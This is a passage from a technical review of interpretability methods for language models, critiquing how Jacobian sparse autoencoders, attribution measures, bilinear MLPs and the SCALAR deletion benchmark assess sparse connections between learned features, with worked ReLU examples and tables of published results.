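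The five pairs of connected latents that Farnik and colleagues published don't show whether the trained network's pairs differ from those in a random network. Most of the five join two latents for the same thing, and a random network might also have such pairs. For example, a latent for "small" before the MLP could connect to a latent for "small" after it. Examining the strongest pairs in the random network would show whether the trained network's pairs are distinctive.

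A more direct test would use networks with a planted circuit, in which the researchers know both the features and the connections. They could train JSAEs on these networks and count how many of the planted connections they recover. They should also plant a circuit in which every feature depends on many others. If JSAEs still produced sparse connections there, the sparsity would come from the method.

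In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test for features alone. They placed 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE with the right number of latents. When all the features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while the other three kinds recovered almost none. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK SAEs recovered 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent, though all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance.

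JSAEs use TopK, the most successful of these designs. But they can find a connection only if their dictionaries contain the features at both ends. If the dictionaries recovered 43 per cent of the features on each side of a layer, and recovery at the two ends were independent, they would contain both ends of only about 18 per cent of the planted connections.

### Random dictionaries and neuron baselines

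Korznikov and colleagues also ran a control that leaves the language model alone and randomises part of the dictionary. On activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, they trained SAEs whose encoder or decoder vectors stayed fixed at random values, and others whose decoder vectors could move only slightly from their random starting directions. The best of these nearly matched fully trained SAEs:

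| Measure | Random baselines | Trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model's behavior | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The baselines with movable decoder vectors are only partly random. Each vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, but it could still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting direction. This leaves a lot of room to learn, because two random directions in a space of over 2,000 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Even so, the results show that these scores don't depend on finding precise directions.

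Korznikov and colleagues didn't measure connections, but their control would also work well for JSAEs. If a pair of SAEs with fixed random decoders could reach nearly the same Jacobian sparsity at the same reconstruction error, there would be little reason to think the directions learned with the penalty were special.

For transcoders, the starting weights can largely determine which latents training produces. Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized each latent's encoder to match a neuron in the MLP, with a little noise, instead of at random. In one layer of a Gemma 3 model, this raised the share of latents whose encoder closely resembled a neuron from 11 to 92 per cent. Training reached the same loss faster. Two transcoders can therefore approximate an MLP equally well with very different latents, and the graphs of connections between those latents could also be very different.

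Individual neurons are also a useful baseline, because they are part of the model and need no extra training. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared them with SAE latents on whole circuits and found that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behavior. The paper measured how many units a task needs, not how many connections each unit has, so JSAE latents might still be more sparsely connected than neurons.

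## What first-order measures miss

The comparisons between trained and random networks count large Jacobian entries, each of which measures how a small change to one feature affects a later feature at one input. Even when these derivatives are accurate, they can give the wrong idea of which features the later feature depends on.

### One unit, several edge strengths

Consider a ReLU unit that reads two features:

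$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1.5)$$

If each feature is either 0 or 1, the unit computes "$a$ and $b$". Its value is 0.5 when both are on and 0 otherwise. At (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), the sum inside the ReLU is negative, so a small change to either feature leaves $y$ at 0. Both derivatives are therefore zero, and the Jacobian shows no connection between $y$ and either feature on three of the four possible inputs.

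At (1,1) both derivatives are 1. Multiplying the derivative by the feature's value gives a predicted drop of 1 in $y$ when $a$ is removed, but $y$ falls by only 0.5 because the ReLU's output cannot go below zero. Removing $b$ as well has no further effect.

Integrated gradients average the derivative along the path from (0,0) to (1,1). The unit is off for the first three quarters of the path, so each feature gets 0.25, and the two attributions add up to the unit's value of 0.5. This calculation keeps the offset of −1.5 fixed. The local interaction basis instead treats the offset as the weight on a third input that always equals 1. If the path also starts with that input at zero, the unit is on all the way along, and the attributions are 1, 1 and −1.5, which also add up to 0.5.

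| Measure at (1,1) | Strength of the edge from $a$ |
|---|---|
| Derivative | 1 |
| Drop in $y$ when $a$ is removed | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, offset fixed | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, offset scaled | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.3, the edge would count under three of these measures but not the fourth. Completeness doesn't help choose between the two versions of integrated gradients, because both satisfy it.

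If all the offsets in a ReLU network count as inputs, doubling every input doubles the output. The derivative with respect to each input is then constant along the path, and the products of each input's value and its derivative sum exactly to the output. But these products can sum exactly to the output without predicting the effect of removing an input. The product for $a$ is 1, and removing $a$ still lowers $y$ by only 0.5.

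### How well derivatives predict larger changes

Farnik and colleagues acknowledge that sparse connections imply a sparse Jacobian, but not the reverse. They defend using the Jacobian by testing how close to linear the map between latents is. If an output latent is a linear function of an input latent, the slope is the same everywhere, so a derivative near zero means even a large change in the input has little effect on the output.

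The first test traced how an output latent changed as one input latent varied from 0 to at least 5, with the other input latents held at their observed values. The pairs were chosen at random from those that were active. Of 10,000 such functions, 88 per cent were linear. Another 10 per cent had the shape of a JumpReLU, which is zero up to some point, then jumps and continues as a straight line. The remaining 2 per cent had neither shape.

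The second test compared the derivative with the change caused by subtracting 1 from the input latent, whose median value is 2.5. In layer 15 of Pythia-410M, the two were nearly equal in size for 97.7 per cent of 10 million pairs.

This agreement is good evidence that most weak connections really are weak. It is less informative about strong ones, because most pairs are near zero in both measurements. A typical connection in this layer has a strength of about 0.0007, so subtracting 1 from its input should change its output by about that much. If fewer than 2.3 per cent of pairs were strong, overall agreement could be this high even if the derivative were wrong for all of them. It would help to know the agreement among, say, the strongest 1 per cent of pairs.

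The failures could also be important even though they are rare. In layer 3 of Pythia-70M, 2.1 per cent of pairs, or about 21 of the 1,024 active pairs per token, had a derivative near zero but a large change in the output latent. A very sparse description, with one strong input for each of the 32 active output latents, would have only 32 edges, so omitting 21 would be serious.

However, these failures may come more from the SAE than from the MLP. Most involve JumpReLU-shaped functions where the input latent is just above the jump, so subtracting 1 from it sends the output latent to zero. The output SAE's TopK step would produce such jumps, because a latent that drops out of the top 32 is set to zero. Many of the 21 pairs could then share one or two output latents that were barely in the top 32.

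Both tests change one latent at a time, so they can't detect interactions between input latents. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 2 in the unit above, which makes $y$ 2.5. With $b$ fixed at 2, $y$ equals $a + 0.5$, which is linear down to $a = 0$. The same is true of $b$ with $a$ fixed at 2. The derivatives correctly predict that removing either feature alone lowers $y$ by 2. Adding those predictions gives a drop of 4 for removing both, but the actual drop is 2.5. The product $ab$ is an even clearer case, since it is always linear in each feature, yet neither feature has any effect when the other is zero.

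We should also expect some linearity when 31 other latents stay fixed, because changing one latent may shift each neuron's input only slightly, leaving it on a nearly straight part of the activation function. Changing ten latents together could shift the input much more.

The Jacobian penalty also makes the derivative a more accurate measure. Farnik and colleagues found noticeably more linear functions with JSAEs than with ordinary SAEs, so the derivative is less reliable for the ordinary SAEs that serve as the baseline.

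A correct derivative can still be a poor guide to the effect of a large change. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* checks its Jacobian against the effect of changes of one millionth, in double precision. This catches mistakes in the calculation but doesn't test how well the derivative predicts large changes, so the paper also computes the exact changes in the latents' values.

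*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends treating large attribution scores as a shortlist of possible edges, to be checked by patching or ablation. It warns that intervening in a transformer can change the attention patterns, gates and normalization that a local attribution holds fixed. Researchers can use these checks to discard edges that turn out not to matter, but not to find edges missing from the shortlist, such as both edges of the AND unit at (1,0).

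### What active latents leave out

JSAEs measure connections only between active latents, so they leave out 32,736 of the 32,768 possible inputs on every token. Some of these would affect the outputs if they were switched on. In the AND unit at (1,0), switching on $b$ would raise $y$ from 0 to 0.5, but neither $b$ nor $y$ is active, so the pair isn't counted.

Farnik and colleagues justify the restriction by pointing out that a TopK SAE can never have a 33rd active latent, which is a good reason to ignore the effect of switching on one more. But a small change to a text can replace one active latent with another, and the derivatives for the active latents don't describe the result. Pooling many tokens recovers the connection between $b$ and $y$ if the sample includes text in which $a$ and $b$ occur together.

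Pooling helps less with suppression. Take a unit that responds to $b$ unless $a$ is present:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - 2a)$$

When $b$ is 1 and $a$ is 0, $y$ is 1. When both are 1, $y$ is 0 and is left out of the count, even though $a$ is the only reason it is off. If $b$ rises to 3 while $a$ stays at 1, $y$ is 1 and the Jacobian shows the negative connection from $a$. The measure detects suppression only when it is incomplete. It would record no edge from a feature to one that it always switches off completely, however much text the researchers sampled.

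Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also miss the suppression at (1,1), because the unit stays off along the whole path, so every attribution is zero. Removing $a$ reveals the suppression, since $y$ rises to 1.

The same restriction applies to attribution graphs, which trace a model's computation on a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the nodes are token embeddings, active transcoder latents and possible outputs. The method freezes the nonlinearities, attention patterns and normalization factors at their values on the prompt, which makes the model linear around that input. It then drops edges with small attributions. For the AND unit at (1,1), freezing the ReLU as active leaves $a + b - 1.5$. Removing $a$ would lower this to −0.5, which the real unit can't output. The graph describes the frozen model exactly, and its sparsity depends partly on which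 latents were active and where the researchers set the cutoff.

### Weak connections that add up

Replace $b$ in the AND unit with 20 weaker features, each with a weight of 0.05:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(a + 0.05\sum_{i=1}^{20} c_i - 1.5\Big)$$

When all the features are 1, $y$ is 0.5, as before. The derivative is 1 for $a$ and 0.05 for each of the others, and removing one of the others lowers $y$ only to 0.45. With a threshold of 0.1, the graph would show $y$ depending only on $a$. But $a$ can't turn the unit on by itself. The 20 weak features together matter as much as $b$ did, and removing ten of them switches the unit off.

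How much weak connections matter depends on whether their effects have the same sign. Suppose an output latent has one connection of strength 0.3 and 31 of strength 0.009, just below the threshold of 0.01, and every input latent has a value of 2.5. The strong connection contributes 0.75. If the weak ones all have the same sign, they contribute 0.70 together, almost as much. If their signs are random, they typically contribute about 0.13.

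The weak connections into an output latent could add up to a large effect or mostly cancel out. Interference from superposition would tend to cancel out. The weak contributions could add up if many input latents' decoder vectors shared a common component and the output latent read from it. That component would be a single variable spread over many latents, and a better dictionary might give it its own latent. The distribution of entry sizes doesn't distinguish the two cases because it leaves out the signs. Distinguishing them requires adding up the weak contributions to each output latent, or deleting the weak connections together and measuring the effect.

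### Measuring interactions between pairs

Farnik and colleagues estimated second derivatives for single latents by measuring how the slope of each function changes over steps of 0.005. For the vast majority of functions, the average second derivative was effectively zero. This confirms that the functions are nearly straight, but it describes how a latent's effect depends on its own value, not on other latents.

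For that, one needs the mixed second derivative, which describes how the effect of input latent $j$ changes as input latent $m$ changes. The formula for the Jacobian of an MLP extends directly:

$$\frac{\partial^2 z_i}{\partial z_j\,\partial z_m} = \sum_\ell a_{i\ell}\,\phi''(z_\ell)\,b_{\ell j}\,b_{\ell m}$$

Here $z_\ell$ is the input to neuron $\ell$, the other $z$ terms are latents, and $a$ and $b$ are the same weights as before. With 32 active latents on each side, each output has 496 pairs of inputs, which gives 15,872 values per token, compared with 1,024 first derivatives. The whole dictionary would have about 18 trillion values.

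Computing second derivatives doesn't help for ReLU networks. A ReLU consists of two straight lines, so $\phi''$ is zero everywhere except at the bend, where it is undefined. In the AND unit, every second derivative is zero at all four inputs. The smooth nonlinearity in Pythia has a nonzero second derivative, but this is still a local measure, so it can miss a bend further away.

Switching features off avoids this problem. The interaction between $a$ and $b$ is the part of their joint effect that remains after subtracting their separate effects:

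$$y(1,1) - y(1,0) - y(0,1) + y(0,0) = 0.5$$

In the AND unit, this is the whole of the output.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, apply this idea to the effects of SAE latents on a model's final behavior. For each prompt, they take the 16 most active latents at one layer and token, remove various subsets while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, and measure the response. They then fit one model that adds up the latents' separate effects and another that also has a term for each pair. Their main measure is the share of the variance in behavior that the additive model fails to explain.

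If each feature is present half the time, the best additive fit to the AND unit is $-0.125 + 0.25a + 0.25b$. This fit leaves only a third of the variance unexplained, even though the unit's computation consists entirely of an interaction.

Ma and colleagues tested six behaviors, such as subject-verb agreement, in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The unexplained share was often small, with a median of about 2 per cent for subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B. As a control, they rotated the 16 contributions among themselves without changing their total or the space they span. That median then rose to 12 per cent, and the SAE latents had a lower median than the rotations in all 18 combinations of model and behavior. Since the model and activations are the same in both cases, the difference must come from the choice of directions.

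Adding pairwise terms improved predictions in all 18 combinations. On subsets not used for fitting, the average rank correlation between predicted and measured responses rose from an already high 0.978 to 0.996. When the researchers removed only half of each latent's contribution, the additive model ranked subsets better in eight of nine settings, as one would expect if linear accounts work best for small changes.

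Interactions were much larger for steering, which pushes a model's activations along chosen directions. Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 published steering directions to Llama-3.1 8B and measured its overall response to 1,400 questions. The additive model left 64 per cent of the variance unexplained, and the pairwise model left 39 per cent.

These results support the view that the effects of SAE latents largely add up, but not that their interactions are sparse. If all 16 latents had equal, independent effects, the additive model would fit perfectly even though every latent would matter. Conversely, the AND unit has only two inputs but is not additive. The experiments also measure the response at the end of the model, so they don't show which later latents carry the effects.

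The method needs many runs of the model. Ma and colleagues sampled 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets for each prompt, and used 256 of them to fit the pairwise model's 137 coefficients. Their estimate of what the pairwise model left unexplained still changed by about 21 per cent when they went from 224 to 256 fitting subsets, so they don't treat it as precise. A pairwise model of all 32 active latents in a JSAE would have 529 coefficients, and each output latent would need its own model.

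Researchers have also proposed a measure for crosscoders, which are dictionaries whose latents reconstruct several layers at once. The measure is based on compact proofs, which are short mathematical guarantees about what a network does. It assumes that features pass through each nonlinearity independently, then bounds the error this causes. For example, if two features contribute 1 and −1 to a ReLU neuron, treating them separately gives 1 + 0 = 1, but the neuron's actual output is 0. For attention, the measure assumes that each head behaves as if only its strongest feature were present.

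A proof covers cases that a sample of text can miss, including pairs of features that rarely occur together. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of features, so 32,768 features would mean about a billion pairs. A guarantee that has to cover the worst case may also be too loose to be useful. The proposal gives formulas and possible experiments, but no results.

### Reading interactions from the weights

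A network can also be built so that its pairwise interactions are exact. Bilinear MLPs are gated MLPs without the nonlinear function, so each neuron simply multiplies two linear readings of the input. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, use this to write each output latent as a sum over pairs of input latents:

$$z_i^{\text{out}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j,m} B_{ijm}\,z_j^{\text{in}}\,z_m^{\text{in}}\Big)$$

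The coefficients $B_{ijm}$ come from the MLP's weights and the two dictionaries, so they are the same on every input. The method therefore needs no text beyond that used to train the SAEs, and no baseline or path. Any offsets in the layer become weights on a constant input, which interacts with the other inputs as they do with one another.

Derivatives are also more informative for a product than for a ReLU. For $y = ab$ at $(a, b) = (1, 0)$, the derivative with respect to $b$ is 1, which correctly shows that $b$ would matter if it were on. A measure restricted to active latents would still discard this derivative because $b$ is off.

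Pearce and colleagues illustrate the method with a latent in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. The latent responds to negations such as "not" and "never", and makes positive words like "good" more likely to come next. Its largest coefficients are for pairs that combine a negation latent with a latent that predicts negative words, while the coefficients for either kind alone are negligible. The latent therefore needs both inputs, like an AND gate. The researchers say they cherry-picked this example.

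To summarize a latent's coefficients, they treat them as a symmetric matrix and find its eigenvectors, which turn the sum over pairs into a sum of squares. A single product becomes two squares with opposite signs:

$$ab = \tfrac14(a+b)^2 - \tfrac14(a-b)^2$$

The negation latent shows this pattern, with two outlying eigenvalues of 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment latent alone activates both eigenvectors equally, so their effects cancel, but adding a negation latent strengthens the positive eigenvector's effect. When the output latent is active, these two eigenvectors alone predict its value with a correlation of 0.76.

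Across three language models, most output latents had a correlation above 0.75 with their two-eigenvector approximation on inputs where the latent was active. This suggests that the interactions behind large activations are simpler than the number of coefficients implies. But a latent with few important eigenvectors can still have many connections, because one eigenvector can overlap with thousands of latents, which would give millions of pairs nonzero coefficients.

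An earlier paper on the same approach, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), describes the eigenvectors themselves as features with sparse interactions. The mathematics guarantees this sparsity even for random weights, as it does for the singular vectors of a linear layer, but it doesn't guarantee that a few eigenvalues will be much larger than the rest. Each output latent also has its own eigenvectors, so the sparse descriptions of different outputs don't share one set of input features.

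Pearce and colleagues tested the method on a small image classifier with a known rule. The network had to answer "true" if an image of a digit resembled a target image or its negative. The weights gave one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector computed the required similarity. The method found the rule without the training data, though the classifier was much simpler than a language model.

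The method's main drawback is that the model must have bilinear layers from the start, so it doesn't apply directly to GPT-2, Pythia or other existing models with different MLPs. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear models reach the same loss as conventional ones when trained for the same time, and a slightly worse loss when trained on the same amount of data. The method also depends on SAEs for its features. The eigenvector approximations improved drastically when the SAEs trained for longer, even though other measures of SAE quality hardly changed, so an SAE can seem fully trained by those measures and still describe interactions poorly.

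### Products inside a dictionary

Other work adds interactions to the SAE itself. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on the middle layer of a 3-billion-parameter model, then trained a second network to predict the SAE's reconstruction error from its latents. The second network has a linear part and a part that multiplies pairs of latents. It gives each latent a vector of 300 numbers and calculates each pair's interaction from the two latents' vectors. This takes 15 million numbers, instead of at least one for each of the 1.25 billion pairs.

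The second network reduced the reconstruction error by 23 per cent, but 95.5 per cent of the correction came from the linear part and only 4.5 per cent from the products. Most of the gain therefore came from giving the SAE, in effect, a second linear decoder.

Training everything together reduced the error by 41 per cent compared with an ordinary SAE, but the additions made up about a third of the combined system's 496 million parameters. Claflin also measured how much the reconstructions changed the model's predictions. The linear part alone reduced this distortion by 50.9 per cent and the products alone by 8.6 per cent. Adding the products to the linear part increased the reduction only slightly, to 51.9 per cent.

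Claflin nevertheless argues that the products capture a separate kind of information about how features combine. The most direct evidence is an experiment in which changing one learned interaction feature affected words differently depending on the combination of formality and emotion (p = 0.027). Claflin had picked this feature from 7,500 for its sensitivity to the test sentences, and the text that activated such features most strongly did not make their meaning clear.

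*PolySAE* (2026) adds products of two and three latents to the decoder and finds that some of these products are easier to interpret. For example, the product of a latent for "coffee" and one for "star" corresponds to contexts about Starbucks. The learned interactions don't simply follow how often two latents occur together, so they carry information that co-occurrence counts would miss.

Both methods measure how latents combine to describe the activations at one place in the model, not how features in one layer produce features in the next. A product in the decoder may only stand in for a latent that the dictionary lacks. A larger dictionary might represent Starbucks with a single latent instead of a product of "coffee" and "star", even though the network's computation would be the same.

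## Deleting connections and measuring the damage

Researchers can also test a connection by running the model without it. Bushnaq and colleagues did this with their interaction graphs, and in November 2025 Fillingham and colleagues introduced SCALAR, an SAE benchmark based on the same idea. It deletes the connections between two SAEs, starting with the weakest, and records how much the model's predictions change. The group used it to compare ordinary TopK SAEs with JSAEs and with its own design, the staircase SAE.

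### How the benchmark works

The first of SCALAR's four steps assigns a strength to each edge, which is a pair of latents, one from each SAE. Fillingham and colleagues calculate integrated gradients from a baseline of zero at 576 points in the training data, and take the root mean square for each edge.

The second step keeps a chosen number of the strongest edges and deletes the rest. As in Bushnaq and colleagues' edge ablation, this takes separate runs of the layer for different later latents. Suppose latents A, B and C come before the layer and X and Y come after it, and the remaining edges run from A and B to X and from C to Y. To calculate X, the method sets C to zero, decodes A and B into activations, runs the layer and encodes the result, but keeps only the value of X. It then repeats this with A and B at zero to calculate Y. Any later latent with no remaining edges is set to zero.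 The second SAE's decoder turns the assembled latents back into activations, and the rest of the model runs as usual. Because every later latent needs its own run, one TopK SAE on GPT-2 small takes up to 24,576 runs per prompt.

The third step compares the predictions with those of the original model. If the original gives next token $t$ a probability of $p(t)$ and the cut-down version gives it $q(t)$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

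$$D = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The divergence is zero when the original model and the cut-down version give every token the same probability. If the original splits its prediction 80 to 20 between two tokens and the cut-down version splits it 50 to 50, the divergence is about 0.19.

In the fourth step, the researchers plot the average divergence against the number of edges they kept. The area under this curve is the absolute score, and lower is better. Dividing the area by the number of possible edges gives the relative score.

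Here are invented results for two pairs of SAEs:

| Edges kept | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair (8 possible edges) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second pair (4 possible edges) | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 | – |

The first pair's curve has an area of 1.5 between one and two edges, 1.2 between two and four, and 0.8 between four and eight, for an absolute score of 3.5 and a relative score of 0.44. The second pair has only two latents on each side and needs every possible edge. Its absolute score of 3.3 is still slightly better than the first pair's, but its relative score of 0.83 is much worse.

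The relative score has the opposite weakness. If we double the number of latents on each side of the first pair by adding ones that never fire, the number of possible edges rises from 8 to 32. The extra edges do nothing, so the curve continues at 0.2. The absolute score worsens to 8.3, but the relative score improves to 0.26.

In the example, a divergence of 0.2 remains with every edge in place, because SAEs don't reconstruct activations perfectly. This error counts toward the score at every point on the curve. Fillingham and colleagues also calculated a version of the score that compares each cut-down circuit with the full SAE circuit instead of the original model. For TopK SAEs on the last MLP layer of their small model, this reduced the score from about 135,000 to 39,000, so most of the original score probably came from reconstruction error.

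The score also depends little on very sparse graphs. Two SAEs with 512 latents each have 262,144 possible edges, and half the width of the curve covers circuits that keep more than half of them. Only 0.4 per cent of the width covers circuits with fewer than 1,000 edges, which a person might hope to read.

### Features that pass through unchanged

Even when the residual stream carries a feature past a layer unchanged, separately trained SAEs can divide it differently, which creates extra edges. The staircase SAE is meant to remove these edges.

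*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) compared 24,576 latents in each layer of GPT-2 small over 10 million tokens to see how often features persist. It counted a latent as passed through if its activations correlated at 0.95 or more with those of some latent in the next layer. A latent for the word "panic", for example, had a close match in each of the first six layers. But more than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and in later layers the share rose to 80 per cent.

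*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), however, cites a 2024 study by Balagansky and colleagues, which found that most features in the residual stream stay relatively unchanged between layers. The two results may differ because one study used a stricter criterion for a match. Balcells and colleagues chose a correlation threshold of 0.95 by checking how correlated two latents had to be before they seemed to mean the same thing, and a lower threshold would count more features as matches.

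A latent could also seem to disappear because the next SAE failed to learn it. If so, the missing feature should show up in the next SAE's reconstruction error, but Balcells and colleagues found no sign of it there. They suggest that such features split or merge. Some features do seem to merge. For example, one latent for mentions of Estonia almost never fired unless two latents in the previous layer had fired, one for Baltic places and one for place names, especially Estonian ones.

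In a staircase SAE, the dictionary grows with each layer. If the first layer has 512 latents, the second has those 512 plus 512 new ones, and the third has 1,536. An old latent keeps its encoder and decoder vectors in every layer, so a feature that passes through unchanged needs only one edge, from its latent to itself. Each layer has its own offsets, which can switch off an old latent that isn't useful there. Sharing the vectors keeps the number of trained parameters almost the same as for separate SAEs.

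The training objective doesn't reward sparse connections, but the layers do have to train the shared vectors together. When Fillingham and colleagues stopped later layers from adjusting the older latents, those layers made little use of them, and the result was worse than ordinary SAEs.

In the full design, 55 to 75 per cent of a layer's active latents came from earlier layers. The layers therefore reuse old latents, but choosing latents at random would give similar figures, because old latents make up half of the second layer's dictionary and 80 per cent of the fifth's.

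### JSAEs on the benchmark

The main tests used a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, which Fillingham and colleagues trained to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. For each MLP layer, they trained JSAEs with 12 different penalty strengths and reported the one with the best score:

| MLP layer | TopK score | JSAE score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 977 | 6,860 | −602% |
| 1 | 55,500 | 41,900 | 24.5% |
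| 2 | 157,000 | 142,000 | 9.6% |
| 3 | 135,000 | 154,000 | −14.1% |

JSAEs did better in the two middle layers and worse in the first and last. The result for layer 0 looks very bad, but its margin of error is 336 percentage points, and both scores are tiny compared with those of the other layers. Fillingham and colleagues suspect that the penalties they tried were too strong there.

They report an overall improvement of 8.54 per cent, but this seems to be an arithmetic mistake. Their table gives some scores in units of 10,000 and others in units of 100,000, and adding the printed numbers without converting them gives exactly 8.54 per cent. After conversion, the improvement is about 1 per cent, well within the margin of error. Choosing the best of 12 penalties also favors JSAEs slightly. This test therefore shows no clear advantage for JSAEs, although they may help in some layers.

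The version of the score that leaves out reconstruction error looks better for them. It fell by up to 81 per cent in layer 1 and 91 per cent in layer 2, but in layer 3 it was worse than for TopK SAEs at every penalty strength. The 91 per cent fall is hard to interpret, because the penalty strength that produced it also made layer 2's ordinary score 2.6 times worse. If a penalty shrank all the later latents almost to zero, deleting edges would change very little, so this version of the score would be excellent even though the SAEs were useless.

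The published comparison covers JSAEs only on the MLP layer. They are hard to extend to a whole transformer block because attention lets every token affect later ones. GPT-2 small can process 1,024 tokens, each with 768 activations, so a full Jacobian across attention would have about 620 billion entries. Fillingham and colleagues estimate that storing it would take over two terabytes of memory.

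Layer normalisation, which the group replaced with DynamicTanh, is a smaller obstacle. For the same 1,024 tokens, its Jacobian has about 600 million entries, while DynamicTanh needs only about 800,000. The group judged 600 million too many to calculate at each training step. This problem looks more practical than fundamental, because layer normalisation connects activations only through their mean and standard deviation. One could therefore calculate the effect on the few active latents without storing the whole matrix.

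### Staircase SAEs on the benchmark

Fillingham and colleagues tested staircase SAEs across MLP blocks, which include the residual stream, and across whole transformer blocks. The table gives their improvement over TopK SAEs, with negative numbers where they did worse:

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP blocks, absolute | 55% | −2% | −7% | −10% |
| MLP blocks, relative | 78% | 49% | 47% | 45% |
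| Transformer blocks, absolute | 7% | −65% | −107% | −126% |
| Transformer blocks, relative | 53% | 73% | 83% | 89% |

The headline results are relative improvements of 59.67 per cent for MLP blocks and 63.15 per cent for transformer blocks, but both figures contain the same units error. Correcting it changes them to about 52 and 72 per cent. It also changes the absolute scores from 19 per cent better to 3 per cent better for MLP blocks, and from 29 per cent worse to 64 per cent worse for transformer blocks.

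The relative scores have a more serious problem. The staircase pairs have twice as many possible edges as the TopK pairs across MLP blocks, and 2, 6, 12 and 20 times as many across the four transformer blocks, but all the curves stop at 262,144 edges. A staircase pair's relative score is therefore the area under only part of its curve, divided by its full number of possible edges. In the earlier example, stopping the padded pair's curve at 8 edges would give a relative score of 3.5/32, or 0.11, instead of 0.26.

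With this method, a staircase pair whose curve matched the TopK curve would get a relative improvement of 50 per cent across an MLP block, and between 50 and 95 per cent across a transformer block. Outside layer 0, every reported improvement is lower than an identical curve would get, so the relative scores are no evidence of sparser interactions in those layers. In layer 0, the staircase SAEs did better on both scores, with a large gain across the MLP block.

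The test on GPT-2 small has the same weakness. Staircase SAEs had twice as many possible edges, and did 38.7 per cent better on the relative score and 22.6 per cent worse on the absolute one. To save computation, Fillingham and colleagues used three prompts and three layers, and kept at most a million of the roughly 600 million edges between two TopK SAEs. The average divergence over this range was between 6 and 10. Replacing GPT-2's predictions with an equal probability for each of its 50,257 tokens would give at most 10.8, so most of these circuits were very poor copies of the model. The test therefore compares two kinds of badly damaged circuit and doesn't show how many edges either kind needs to work.

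Sharing latents between layers did not make them harder to interpret. In a blinded comparison of 1,000 TopK latents with 1,000 staircase latents from GPT-2 small, people preferred the TopK latent 348 times and the staircase latent 342 times, and had no preference 310 times.

### What deletion adds to derivatives

Deletion can detect weak connections that add up, such as the 20 weak inputs in the earlier example. If later layers used the unit they feed, deleting those inputs together would damage the model's predictions. Conversely, deleting an edge with a large derivative does no damage if the rest of the model doesn't use its effect.

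Deleting many edges together also reveals effects that redundancy would otherwise hide. Balcells and colleagues removed one latent at a time and measured the effect on latents in the next layer. They point out that a latent can seem to have no effect if another one causes the same later latent to fire. SCALAR eventually deletes both edges, and the damage appears when the second is deleted.

But as with edge ablation on interaction graphs, the deletions can put the model in a state it never reaches on real text. Any single latent is often zero, but a token rarely has only two of its usual ten latents active. Layer normalisation can make this worse. If four latents contribute equally in perpendicular directions and the method removes three, the activation vector becomes half as long, and normalisation then roughly doubles the effect of the remaining latent. The later latents also come from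 separate runs, each with its own TopK step, so the assembled set can contain more than $k$ active latents. Some of the measured damage may therefore come from the procedure rather than the missing connections.

An alternative is to replace latents with their values on an altered prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does this for Gemma-2-2B. Only latents whose values differ between the original and altered prompts can get a nonzero attribution, which leaves about 10,700 to 31,100 candidates out of 425,984 on each example. The result therefore depends on the choice of altered prompt, and a latent with the same value on both prompts can't count as important even if it affects the output.

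Reconstruction error is also a larger problem in bigger models. The SAEs in that study left between 6 and 53 per cent of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. Balcells and colleagues add the unexplained part back after removing a latent, so their results reflect only the removal. SCALAR's main score is calculated without this correction.

The order of deletion still depends on gradients, and SCALAR averages them over only five points on each path. Repeating the calculation on different data gave nearly identical strengths, but this shows only that they are stable. The TopK step is a particular problem because it creates jumps, which the gradients miss. Suppose a later latent stays at 0 until its input reaches 2, then jumps to 3 and rises with a slope of 1. When the input is 4, the latent's value is 5, but the average slope along the path gives an attribution of only 2. The ranking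 can also miss suppression, as in the earlier example.

A poor ranking deletes important edges early, which makes a network look denser than it is. A curve that stays low with few edges is therefore good evidence that those edges are enough, but a high curve might only reflect a bad ranking. Differences in ranking quality could also bias the comparison between SAEs. Farnik and colleagues found that JSAEs make the map between latents closer to linear, so gradients may rank JSAE edges more accurately.

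One could check the ranking against others. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* describes a method that learns the connections between SAE latents in neighboring layers from their activations, without gradients. But the method averages each latent over all tokens in a prompt, so it can't identify which token an effect came from. Fillingham and colleagues also tested only trained models, so their curves have no random-network baseline.

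### Deletion tests in 2026

SCALAR removes an edge from all text or none of it, whereas *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) chooses which connections to keep separately for each token. It builds on the compact-proofs measure described earlier and trains crosscoders on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. For each MLP neuron and token, a penalty discourages input from every crosscoder latent except the one that contributes most. The test then deletes the input from all the other latents.

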